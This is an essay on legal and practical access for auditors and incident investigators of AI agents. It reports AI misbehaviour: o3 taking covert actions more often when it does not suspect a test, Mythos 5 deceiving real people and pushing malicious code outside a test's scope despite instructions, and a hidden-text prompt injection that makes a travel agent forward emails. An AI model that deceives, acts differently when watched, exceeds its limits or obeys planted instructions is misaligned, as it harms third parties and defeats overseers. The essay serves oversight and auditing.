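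Suppose an auditor wants to know why the AI travel agent books wrong dates. With query access alone, she could send it a thousand invented emails that each reschedule a meeting, and count the errors. Its written reasoning might show that it read the new date but used the old one. From logs of real bookings, she could learn whether her invented emails resemble the ones that cause errors. With access to the model's internals, she could look for signs that it had encoded the new date. But she would probably need an incident report or an interview to learn how long the employer's engineers had known about the fault.

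Experts disagree on how to label levels of access. Brundage and colleagues classify access to a model's written reasoning as "gray-box", but *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies it as black-box, along with access to versions of a model that lack safety training. The parties to a contract that promises "gray-box access" could therefore expect different things, so it is safer to list the specific items the contract covers.

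### Whether queries are enough

In 2024 Stephen Casper and co-authors argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor who can only query a model can't reach reliable conclusions about it. Any set of prompts covers only a tiny part of what users might type, and an auditor who sees only answers has little evidence of why a model failed. The auditor may also miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular input triggers.

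Since then, models have become better at recognising tests. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment that Apollo, which evaluates models for deception, ran with OpenAI on the model o3. The researchers edited o3's written reasoning and measured how often it then took covert actions, such as withholding information relevant to its task. The rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed passages in which o3 speculated that it was in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages. An auditor who could only send queries could not have run this experiment, and might have assumed that the model normally behaves as well as it did when it suspected a test.

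Written reasoning may not be enough either. When Anthropic examined the internals of its model Mythos Preview, it found signs of test awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model put into words. An auditor who saw only the written reasoning would have missed most of those cases. The figures should be read with caution because methods for interpreting a model's internals are uncertain, and a pattern associated with tests does not prove that the model recognised one. Anthropic's own staff made the measurement, so it suggests what outsiders could learn from such access but does not show what they have been allowed to see. Apollo and AVERI, the auditing institute that helped write Apollo's article, also have a stake in deeper access.

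Even so, Casper's argument has held up well for claims that a model won't do something. A single failed test proves that a failure is possible, but passing a thousand tests proves rather little if the model may have behaved better because it was being tested. The argument matters less for the travel agent, because an employer that wants to know how often the agent exceeds a 200-euro limit can learn most of that from test bookings and its own logs, without inspecting the weights.

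Few outsiders get anything close to white-box access. Brundage and colleagues report that at the end of 2025, most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. A few, including Apollo, the research organisation METR and the British and American government institutes, had tested models before release. In the deeper pilots, evaluators also received some written reasoning, limited internal documents, a version of the model without safety training and one staff interview. OpenAI also assured METR that the findings of a 2025 evaluation did not contradict the company's internal results, which was useful context, but METR could not verify it.

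Outside evaluators often lack time as much as access. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. In three weeks or less, evaluators can run existing tests but usually can't design new ones or repeat those that failed. Developers have also updated models during an evaluation, which can make earlier results useless.

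### Proposals for better audits

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, so that readers of an audit know how much it can support.

- A limited audit takes a few weeks and relies on queries, some written reasoning and a few documents. It might cost $300,000 to $600,000. It can catch glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents, but the auditor takes much of what the company tells her on trust.
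- A moderate audit takes months and costs about $1 million or more. The auditor sees some of the model's internals, interviews staff and repeats a sample of the company's own tests. She also checks that the model she examined is the one customers use.
- A high-assurance audit runs for years, with access to the weights and to any decision or employee the auditor considers relevant.
- A very high-assurance audit should detect even deliberate deception by the company, in the way that inspectors verify arms-control treaties.

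They recommend a limited audit for every frontier developer and, soon, a moderate one for the most advanced. They consider the two higher audit levels not yet feasible. Neither of the lower levels is likely to catch fraud, so a company that advertises passing one could still have committed it.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine the whole company. An accurate audit of a developer's best-known product can still miss a riskier model that staff use in-house. Whole-company audits could therefore cover the agents whose records only the developer holds. An agent can change even when its weights don't, for example when someone gives it a new payment tool. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's conclusions lapse automatically after a material change, though nobody has settled how large that change must be.

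In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of assessment organisations, published its own standard, AEF-1. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises what the standard says an evaluator needs: at least open-ended query access (ideally also access to internals), enough computing power and time, and control over the evaluation's scope and methods and how the results are presented. AEF-1 gives evaluators a common list of terms to ask for, but no developer has to accept them.

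SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, has published how it applies the standard. It asks for versions without safety filters, to learn what a model could do if someone got around the filters. If it thinks its access was insufficient, it says so in its public report. That gives the developer a reason to grant more access, but only if the developer's customers or regulators read the report.

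The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has more legal weight. Developers sign it voluntarily and can show that they comply with the AI Act by following it. Signatories agree to have independent outside evaluators assess their most advanced models, unless a model is similarly safe to one already assessed or they can't find a qualified evaluator despite searching early. The evaluators must have "appropriate" access, and the Code treats 20 business days as enough for most evaluations. After release, signatories must also offer an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards.

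The Code doesn't define "appropriate" precisely, but refers to best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues interpret these as three rising levels, from queries with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. Apollo wants the AI Office to issue guidelines under which the state of the art includes access to model internals. It also proposes that outside evaluators get whatever kind of access the developer's own evaluators relied on, unless the developer can show that they don't need it. This is sensible, because a developer can hardly call a tool unnecessary for judging a model's safety when its own staff used it for that. An evaluator who gets less access than the Code provides for can complain to the AI Office, but the Code gives no right to sue for it.

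Companies promise less in their own policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 25% on having outsiders repeat evaluations, because the company promised outside testing of its safeguards only "if we deem that a deployment warrants" it. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the leading developers' industry body, likewise describes outside assessment as something to use "where appropriate".

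### Sharing users' logs in Europe

Tests on invented tasks can't measure how often an agent goes wrong in real use, so an auditor may also want users' logs. The company then needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR to share them with the auditor.

Consent is a poor ground, because the employee who booked the trip to Lyon can't consent for the client's colleague in hospital. The ground for legal obligations requires a law that demands the audit, which a voluntary audit lacks. The company will usually have to rely on its legitimate interests, and must do three things:

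1. Identify a lawful interest, such as finding out why its agent gets dates wrong.
2. Check that the auditor really needs personal data. If invented emails or masked logs would answer her question, the company can't give her the originals.
3. Weigh its interest against those of the people in the logs, including whether they would expect an outsider to read about them.

A masked sample of 200 bookings would probably pass this test, but six months of everyone's mailboxes would probably fail. The company must also tell people what kinds of recipients receive their data, and people can object. British law has the same legal ground, and its newer list of interests that need no weighing covers matters such as crime and emergencies, but not safety audits.

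The colleague's hospital stay is harder, because Article 9 bans the use of health data unless an exception applies. Besides a legitimate interest, the company would need her explicit consent, an EU or national law that permits the use for research, or another exception. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, a single sensitive item can bring the whole set under the ban. The company should therefore remove sensitive details before the auditor opens anything. But no filter catches everything, and running one is itself a use of sensitive data, so a company has no entirely safe way under current law to arrange an honest audit of real logs.

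An auditor who only follows the company's instructions is its processor. The two must then sign a data-processing contract, and the company remains responsible. But the European Data Protection Board's guidelines treat an accounting firm as a controller when it decides what data it needs for an audit and how long to keep them. A safety auditor with the autonomy that AEF-1 requires would probably be a controller as well. She would then need her own legal ground for processing the data and would have to answer access requests herself.

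A model's developer often can't share the logs of a company's agent without the company's permission. For the Lyon booking, Anthropic or OpenAI would be the employer's processor and would break the GDPR by showing the log to its own auditor without the employer's authority. A developer that wants to audit how agents behave in real use therefore needs permission from its business customers, preferably in the contract.

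### Wiretap and consent claims in America

American law has no general equivalent of Article 6, but users can sue if a company shares their conversations without consent. In September 2026 two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI, alleging that it misled them about privacy because people at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Users could make a similar complaint about a safety audit that their provider never mentioned.

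The federal Wiretap Act bans intercepting a communication in transit, but one party's consent is generally enough to allow it, so a user could consent for a conversation with her agent. California's wiretap law requires everyone's consent, which is difficult to get when an agent reads other people's emails. An auditor who reads stored logs weeks later is probably not intercepting anything under the federal act, but one who receives a live feed might be. PPC Land's *ChatGPT sued over secret data transfers to Meta and Google* (2026) describes a separate suit, filed in May, over tracking code that allegedly sent users' queries to those companies in real time. That allegation fits wiretap law better than a later review of stored chats does.

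*The Wave Continues to Build* (Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis, 2026) traces many of these lawsuits to *Ambriz v. Google*, a case about AI tools in call centres. In 2025 the judge let that case proceed, partly because Google was allegedly able to use the calls for its own purposes. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that many recent rulings on whether to dismiss such cases have favoured the people suing, though they could still lose. If courts apply the same reasoning to audits, an auditor who may use the logs only for the audit would be safer than one who may keep them for her own research.

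If the Stored Communications Act covers AI providers, they generally need a sender's or recipient's consent before showing conversations to an auditor. A provider could put that consent in its terms of service, but it would be better to ask users directly whether outside safety auditors may read their chats, and to sample only from those who agree. The sample would be less representative, because people with something to hide would tend to refuse, but the auditor could report that limitation with the results.

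### Researchers who test without permission

Researchers who test systems without a contract risk losing their accounts or being sued for breaking the terms of service. In the United States they may also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which punishes unauthorised access to computers. Since 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research. The policy clearly covers someone looking for a way to break into an AI agent, but it may not cover someone testing whether the agent gives dangerous medical advice. It also doesn't stop private companies from suing.

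A safe harbour is a promise, by law or by the company, not to punish research that meets certain conditions. Shayne Longpre and co-authors proposed one for AI in 2024 that would protect researchers from lawsuits and account bans. The bans matter because a company can impose one in seconds without going to court. Later that year the US Copyright Office declined to exempt AI safety research from the law against breaking digital locks, partly because it thought the researchers' main problem was losing access to the services, which copyright law couldn't fix.

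Brundage and colleagues support both kinds of protection, as long as researchers responsibly disclose what they find and don't misuse sensitive information. They warn that blanket immunity could leave neither the developer nor the auditor liable for harm. Companies can publicly promise these protections without waiting for a law. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports on a workshop that also called for legal protection for outside evaluators.

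The EU Code already contains a safe harbour of this kind. Signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators for their assessments or for publishing them. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, endanger public safety or break EU law by accessing users' confidential data. If they come across such data, they must collect no more than they need and delete it as soon as they legally can. A signatory can normally delay publication for at most 30 business days after it learns of the findings.

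Even a generous safe harbour only protects tests a researcher can already run, and doesn't give her any records. It also covers only the systems of the company that offers it. The model's developer couldn't authorise her, on the employer's behalf, to email hidden instructions to the employer's AI travel agent to see whether it would forward the mailbox. She could instead set up a similar agent with an invented mailbox and test that.

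### Leaks, cost and competence

Companies worry most about leaks. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that even partial access can reveal secrets, because an evaluator who sees the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word can work out details of its design. An evaluator who works for several developers might also accidentally pass one company's methods to another. In a 2026 report supported by Google, the British defence think tank RUSI proposes common access tiers so that security measures can match the risk.

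These worries are reasonable, especially for weights, which a thief could use without the developer's safeguards. But an auditor can often study a model's internals while the weights stay on the developer's servers, and secure review methods exist for most other secrets. Companies already show sensitive accounts to financial auditors and unreleased products to testing laboratories. The risk of a leak is a good reason to control how auditors work, but not to limit them to queries.

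A cost of a million dollars is small for a company that spends billions on computing, but an employer with one AI travel agent would never pay it. Staff time may be a bigger constraint, because someone has to prepare and supervise the access and answer questions. Twenty business days can also delay a release, and the developer may change the model so much in that time that the audit describes an old version. Standard terms would save some negotiation, and an employer could ask someone outside the team to check a sample of its logs.

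Developers also doubt that enough competent auditors exist, and many experts own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues suggest accrediting auditors, training academic researchers and letting a lead auditor hire specialists for narrow tasks. They would bar the lead auditor from owning shares in the company, but let others take part if they disclose theirs. This compromise is tolerable while the field is small, as long as the published report includes the disclosures.

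### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

A more serious objection to auditors is that the audited company usually chooses and often pays them. Even if the fee doesn't depend on the result, an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues note that Enron, the energy company that collapsed in a 2001 accounting scandal, paid its auditor $27 million for consulting on top of $25 million for the audit.

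Rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. There are so few frontier developers that a specialist AI auditor could hardly stay below that. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help to start. Companies would then no longer pay their own auditors directly. But the Forum's members are the companies that the auditors would assess, so someone else should decide who gets the money.

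Evaluators can depend on others for computing power and access to models, as well as for money. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that researchers who designed their own tests but relied on others for computing power or model access never achieved more than partial independence. In a 2025 international exercise on AI agents, Kenya's AI safety institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing. The published record doesn't show that Kenya ran any models itself. An evaluator who relies on others to run models can't easily repeat a test when she doubts the result, and a developer that supplies free access can withdraw it after a critical report.

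Confidentiality clauses can also keep an auditor from publishing her findings. Developers can fairly ask to check a draft for trade secrets and for details that would help an attacker. SecureBio allows this check but doesn't let developers remove unfavourable results, and it states whether any redaction affects its conclusions. Every audit contract should include these terms, because readers have little more reason to trust an audit the company can edit than the company's own publicity.

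If a company suppresses a serious finding, the auditor may be able to go to a regulator. The EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and it protects contractors as well as employees. A confidentiality agreement can't remove that protection, though an auditor must normally report to the company or an authority before going public. California's SB 53 protects only certain employees of the developer, so an outside auditor should negotiate a right to report to the authorities before signing a confidentiality agreement.

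## Investigating an incident

An investigator has to explain one event that has already happened, using whatever records survive, whereas an auditor can choose her own test cases. The investigator may work for the employer, the developer or a regulator. Her right to see each record depends on which of them she works for, but she needs to find out much the same things in each case.

### Three kinds of cause

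Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups, adapting methods that aviation uses to study human error. System factors stay the same from one use of the agent to the next, and include its training, system prompt and scaffolding. Contextual factors belong to the particular task, such as a vague instruction, a misleading web page or a tool with more permissions than the job needs. Cognitive errors are visible failures in doing the task, such as overlooking or misunderstanding something, choosing badly, or carrying out a good plan wrongly. Calling these errors "cognitive" doesn't imply that the agent thinks like a person.

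| Kind of cause | What the investigator asks | Most useful records |
|---|---|---|
| System | Did the agent's training or design make this error likely? | System prompt, scaffolding logs, technical documentation, change logs |
| Contextual | Did the task, the tools or the information lead it astray? | User's prompt, emails and web pages it read, tool permissions and errors |
| Cognitive | What did it do wrong with what it had? | Written reasoning, answers and actions |

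The agent's reasoning and actions can also point to the other two kinds of cause. To reconstruct the incident, the investigator needs the model's exact version and settings, and access to a working copy.

Change logs matter because a fault can start with an update users don't know about. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI said the cause may have been a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial, which nobody could have worked out from one customer's log.

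### An email that takes over the agent

Suppose someone posing as a hotel in Lyon emails the employee a booking confirmation. The email contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI agent reading it to forward her last fifty emails to an outside address, and the AI travel agent does so. This is a prompt injection, in which text planted in an email or web page takes over the agent.

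The investigator would start with the email exactly as the model received it, because a copy on screen would hide the planted text. She would then check the agent's permissions. An agent that books trains has to read some emails, but it has little need to forward them to strangers. If its permissions allowed that, they are a contextual cause, which the employer can fix the same day.

Investigators next examine the scaffolding logs, which may show that a filter for hidden instructions missed this one, or that nobody had installed a filter. The change log might show that an engineer had loosened the filter a week earlier.

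The agent's written reasoning may show whether it mistook the hidden text for the employee's request, or recognised that the instruction came from a stranger and obeyed it anyway. Ezell and colleagues raise the same two possibilities for EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Marking outside text more clearly might prevent the first error but would do less to prevent the second.

Finally, she could run the same model version many times on an invented mailbox, with and without the planted text. A single rerun would prove little, because a model can respond differently to identical inputs. If the agent forwarded emails in most runs with the text and in none without it, she could be fairly confident that the text caused the forwarding.

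When several agents work together, the agent that sent the emails may not be the one that read the planted text. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore want security reports to cover messages between agents and which agent delegated which task.

### What to report and what to keep

A full account of this incident would expose fifty private emails and show others how to repeat the attack. Ezell and colleagues therefore separate what belongs in an incident report from what a company should keep for investigators who ask.

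The report would give the exact model and system version, any settings that aren't sensitive, and links to published documentation. It would also describe the agent's tools, including what they can do and what they collect about the user, and provide redacted excerpts of the relevant parts of the log.

The company would keep the complete inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component, along with its internal documentation and change logs. It would also keep details of how the agent used each tool, such as which credentials it had and what was in a shopping cart before and after the tool was used. If an incident is severe enough, investigators might need secure access to the scaffolding code or the model's internals.

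The division is sensible, but it lets the company decide what is sensitive. Keeping records "upon request" helps only if someone has a right to request them. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme depends on voluntary cooperation where no law requires it, and that no secure system exists for sharing such records between organisations. Public incident databases rely mostly on news stories and volunteers, so they rarely contain enough information to establish a cause. A central store of full records would help investigators, but it would also attract hackers. The experts Pustozerova and colleagues consulted warned of attacks on the reporting system.

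### Article 73 of the AI Act

Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
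- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The report is normally due no later than 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must immediately tell the provider and then the authority. If it can't reach the provider, it takes over the duty to report.

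The provider must also investigate without delay. But until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. It does not need their permission, so it can fix a dangerous fault as soon as it has told them. For an agent, replacing the model or rewriting the system prompt would plainly be an alteration. It is less clear whether letting the agent keep editing its own memory breaks the rule. Saving a copy of everything before changing anything would avoid the problem.

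Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it will cover few companies until the postponed rules on high-risk systems take effect. Providers that the AI Office supervises will report to the Office instead of a national authority.

The travel agent isn't high-risk, so its employer would have no duty under Article 73 to report the forwarded emails. But sending them to a stranger is a personal data breach, so the GDPR, like British law, would require the employer to notify the data-protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk.

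Developers of the most advanced models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office. Under the Code of Practice, their reports should include the chain of events and an analysis of the root cause. When the Code was still a draft, Ezell and colleagues pointed out that the EU had not described how to do such an analysis or what information to base it on.

### The British test of July 2026

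On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual traffic leaving a system on which it was testing AI agents' hacking skills. They stopped the tests within an hour. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff then reviewed all 122 runs, using automated scanning and expert reading. In ten runs, agents had taken a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it deceived people while trying to get malicious code into a real open-source project. A project maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

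AISI had run the tests on its own systems, so it already had the transcripts (the full logs of each run). It also had the model's complete written reasoning. The news site The Record reports that Anthropic uses a smaller model to summarise Mythos 5's reasoning, so many investigators would not have the full text.

The transcripts named real people, so AISI and Anthropic let only a few researchers at each organisation read the originals and let a larger group see redacted versions (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). AISI is also giving the transcripts to METR for an independent review. This arrangement seems a good model for other investigations, though it depended on both organisations wanting to cooperate.

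Some of the causes were in the setup. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task appear impossible within the rules. But in other runs, the agent broke them even with the right instructions.

Mythos 5 had often written that the project's maintainer was a simulated character in the test, but iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* also quotes its reasoning that "GitHub is genuinely real". Despite that sign to the contrary, an investigator with only the log might have concluded that the agent had mistaken a real person for a simulated one. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the scenario to find out whether such a mistake had caused the attack.

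1. They stopped the transcript just before a key action and produced the kind of summary that agents use to continue a long task.
2. They edited the summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.
3. They let the model continue, with a simulator inventing the replies it would have received from the internet. In separate runs, they asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

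After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even after 16 edits, it attacked in every run in which it continued the task. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

Correcting the facts therefore changed the model's answers much more than its actions. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of "motivated reasoning", partly because every clearly invalid argument they found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They acknowledge relying heavily on what the models wrote about themselves and lacking the information about training needed to explain the behaviour with confidence. They also left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay results because it suspected a simulation too often. Replays will be less useful to investigators if later models do the same.

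Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs in which the model went beyond the test. Anthropic has the weights and training records, which AISI lacked. But AISI designed and ran the test, and the tenth such run involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose weights Anthropic doesn't have. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI also disagree about whether newer Claude models behaved better in later tests because of improved training or because they more often realise that they are being tested.

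Even a developer with full access may not find the cause of an incident. In a separate assessment of four incidents in its own tests, Anthropic examined Mythos 5's internals and training but could not identify a single root cause of the model's biased reasoning. Anthropic also withdrew its first explanation, that the incidents were closer to operational failures, because it had relied too much on the model's stated beliefs.

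Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found only three of the four incidents. While assembling records for METR, its staff discovered that the search had missed some transcripts, including those that contained the fourth. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing its corrections, but the episode is good evidence for letting outsiders ask for records.

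METR's contract for that investigation gives it wide access to transcripts and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information. It lasts eight weeks, and both sides must agree to any extension. METR has had weaker terms for other work. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could veto or redact the review, although Anthropic redacted nothing.

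### Air-accident investigation

Air-accident investigators can obtain evidence without a contract with the manufacturer. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can demand records, enter the crash site and take the flight recorders. It doesn't regulate airlines, so it is free to criticise the agency that does. EU law gives national investigators similar access and independence. International rules make preventing accidents the sole purpose of an investigation and leave others to assign blame.

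The NTSB hears the whole cockpit voice recording, but federal law forbids it to release the audio. It publishes only the parts of the transcript it considers relevant to the accident. Someone suing the airline can get more only if a judge examines the material in private and finds that a fair trial requires it. British judges weigh the benefits of disclosure against the harm to future investigations. In 2016, the High Court gave police the cockpit film of the Shoreham air show crash, which killed 11 people, but not the pilot's statements to investigators.

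Much of this would work for AI agents. An investigator could read a full log but publish only the entries that explain the incident, which would keep the colleague's hospital stay private. The NTSB also lets manufacturers help because they know their aircraft best, but it doesn't let them control its conclusions. An AI developer could help in the same way, without a veto over the findings.

Short retention periods for agents' logs create a risk that the record of an incident will be deleted before anyone can inspect it. A cockpit voice recording was lost this way in January 2024, after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in flight. The recorder kept only two hours of audio, and nobody switched it off in time after landing, so it recorded over the event. Congress ordered 25-hour recorders that year.

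The reason for protecting cockpit recordings applies only partly to AI agents. Pilots and engineers may say less if they expect their words to appear in the news or in court. This concern doesn't apply to a model, but its developer can create a similar problem through training. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising a model for writing about cheating led it to hide the cheating. A developer that responded to an investigation by training the model not to write incriminating reasoning could therefore leave less evidence for the next investigator.

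### Data recorders in cars

Most new cars have an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of data around a crash, such as speed and braking. Under the US Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data belongs to the car's owner or, if the car is leased, to the lessee. Anyone else may read it only in these cases:

- a court or another authority with jurisdiction authorises it;
- the owner or lessee consents, which can include agreeing to a subscription that explains how the data will be used;
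- federal safety investigators or regulators need it for an authorised investigation and generally don't disclose whose car it was;
- emergency medical responders need it;
- traffic safety researchers use it without disclosing whose car it was.

A closed list like this would be useful for agents because everyone would know in advance who could see a log. The ownership rule fits agents less well. A few seconds of braking data reveal little about anyone but the driver, whereas the Lyon log describes the client, the colleague and the employee. If the employer owned the whole log, it could consent for all of them. Consent through a subscription would also be too easy to obtain, since providers could include it in subscription terms that few users read.

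The Act covers only data held in the recorder, not what a connected car sends to its manufacturer. Most agents are more like the connected car, because a company's servers hold their logs. American rules also require carmakers that install recorders to ensure a tool for reading them is commercially available. There is no equivalent rule for agents, so an investigator may have to learn a new log format for each one.

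EU law requires event data recorders in new cars but forbids them to store anything that identifies the particular car or its owner, and authorities may use the data only to research and analyse accidents. Braking data is still useful without those identifiers, but investigators might not be able to tell what went wrong from an agent's log if names and other identifying details were removed.

### An independent investigator for AI

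In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, modelled partly on the NTSB. The events of 2026 have strengthened the case for one. AISI investigated a test it had designed, and Anthropic investigated its own models. Both were candid, but the next organisation might not be. A regulator could investigate instead, but companies may be less open with an authority that can fine them, and the regulator's own mistakes may have contributed to the incident.

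The United States has tried something similar for computer security. The Cyber Safety Review Board, created in 2022, published a harsh report on Microsoft's security failures in 2024. But it could not compel anyone to give it documents, some of its members worked for technology companies, and no statute protected it. In January 2025 the government dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese attacks on American phone companies. An AI board would need the power to demand records, full-time staff, and a legal basis that a new administration couldn't quickly remove.

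The board could not investigate every mistake. Agents make small errors constantly, and many go unnoticed, whereas plane crashes are rare and hard to hide. The board should take only incidents that caused serious harm or came close to it, and leave smaller ones, such as the Lyon booking, to the employer. It would also have to compete for engineers with developers that can pay far more.

It is reasonable to keep interviews and the board's own conclusions out of court to encourage candour, but the original log should remain available to victims under the ordinary rules on evidence. If everything the board collects were kept out of court, as some advocates would probably want, a company could use an investigation to keep its log from the people it had harmed.

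In aviation, the country where a crash happened normally leads the investigation, and the countries where the aircraft was designed, built and registered can send representatives. Under similar rules, Britain could have led the investigation of the July incident because it hosted the test, and American investigators could have taken part because the models came from American companies. But an agent can affect people in a dozen countries within an hour, so governments would have to agree in advance on who leads and how quickly the others get the records.

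## Answering a trade-secret objection

The holder of an agent's records may object that they contain trade secrets, even when an inspector has a clear right to see them. This is sometimes true, but regulators and courts can usually demand secret information anyway, so the main dispute is about who sees it and on what terms.

An inspection can involve both the developer's secrets, mainly the weights, and the secrets of the business that runs the agent, mainly the system prompt and what the agent has stored. An inspector should ask whose secret it is, because the company that objects may be holding it for someone else, such as a client.

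### Four questions

1. Is the information really secret? The EU's Trade Secrets Directive protects information only if people who normally deal with that kind of information don't generally know it and can't easily get it, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. British law uses the same definition. The American one is similar, and the owner has to prove that the information meets it, according to Vinti and Choy (2026), in *AI Everywhere, Secrets at Risk*.
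2. Does the inspector's power override secrecy? A statutory demand or a court order usually does. An auditor who relies on a contract gets only what the contract gives her. A confidentiality clause between the employer and the developer doesn't defeat a court order, though it may require the employer to warn the developer first.
3. Would disclosure to this particular inspector destroy the information's value? A price list loses its value if a competitor reads it, but not if a data-protection official does.
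4. Can conditions prevent that? If they can, the holder has good reason to ask for them but not to refuse access.

### The Trade Secrets Directive and *Dun & Bradstreet*

The EU Trade Secrets Directive mainly targets rivals who steal or misuse secrets. Article 1 preserves EU and national laws that require companies to disclose secrets to the authorities or the public in the public interest, and Article 3 treats disclosure that the law requires or allows as lawful. An employer that gives a regulator the developer's confidential documents under a valid order therefore hasn't misappropriated them. Article 5 protects journalists, and people who reveal wrongdoing to protect the general public interest. Testing a product that is on public sale is also a lawful way to learn its secrets, unless the tester has validly agreed not to.

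The main precedent for someone seeking information about herself is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator had refused a woman a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment rated her a poor risk. The credit agency told her that it had weighted certain data about her equally, and claimed trade secrecy for the rest. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she needed the mathematical formula and the value she had received for each factor. He also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

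The Court of Justice of the European Union held that she was entitled to an explanation of how the agency had used her data, but it did not give her a right to the formula. An algorithm alone, it said, would not be intelligible enough to count as an explanation. If a controller believes that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Denuit's *A clear explanation must accompany any decision* adds that national law may not systematically exclude access in order to protect trade secrets. Austrian law had done so as a rule.

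Suppose a hiring agent rejects an applicant without any human involvement, and the employer says the agent's instructions are secret. If explaining the decision would reveal those instructions, the employer would have to show them to the authority. This right to an explanation covers only fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, so it wouldn't help the employee whose agent booked the wrong train. If her employer withheld part of a memory file about her as a trade secret, it would probably have to show that part to the authority too, but the judges didn't have to decide that.

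Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* predicts further questions about when and how companies should refer their trade secrets to the authorities, and more work for those authorities. A company could delay disclosure by referring everything to an authority with a long backlog. The person requesting access should therefore ask for the undisputed part immediately, since under the GDPR's recitals trade secrets should not lead to a refusal of all information.

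### What European inspectors must keep confidential

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who helps apply the Act to protect the trade secrets they obtain, including source code. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary for assessing risks and using their powers, so a company can object to an excessive request. Authorities must also secure the data and delete it once they no longer need it. But Article 78 mostly governs how officials handle secrets they have obtained, and it doesn't allow a company to withhold information that an authority needs.

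Secrets can also leak to the company under investigation. Suppose the European Commission plans to fine a model's developer, and its evidence includes an employer's log with a confidential price list. The developer has a right to answer the evidence, but the employer doesn't want the developer's sales staff to read its prices. Article 8 of the regulation the Commission adopted in July 2026 addresses this by giving the developer two kinds of access after it receives the Commission's preliminary findings.

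The developer gets every document that the findings mention, with the secrets redacted. Only a limited number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read the full file. They must accept terms that forbid them to share anything, even with their client, and the Commission can require them to read some documents at its premises. Any of them who takes a job with the developer or a competitor during the investigation or in the following three years must tell the Commission and confirm that they no longer have access. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from these outsiders.

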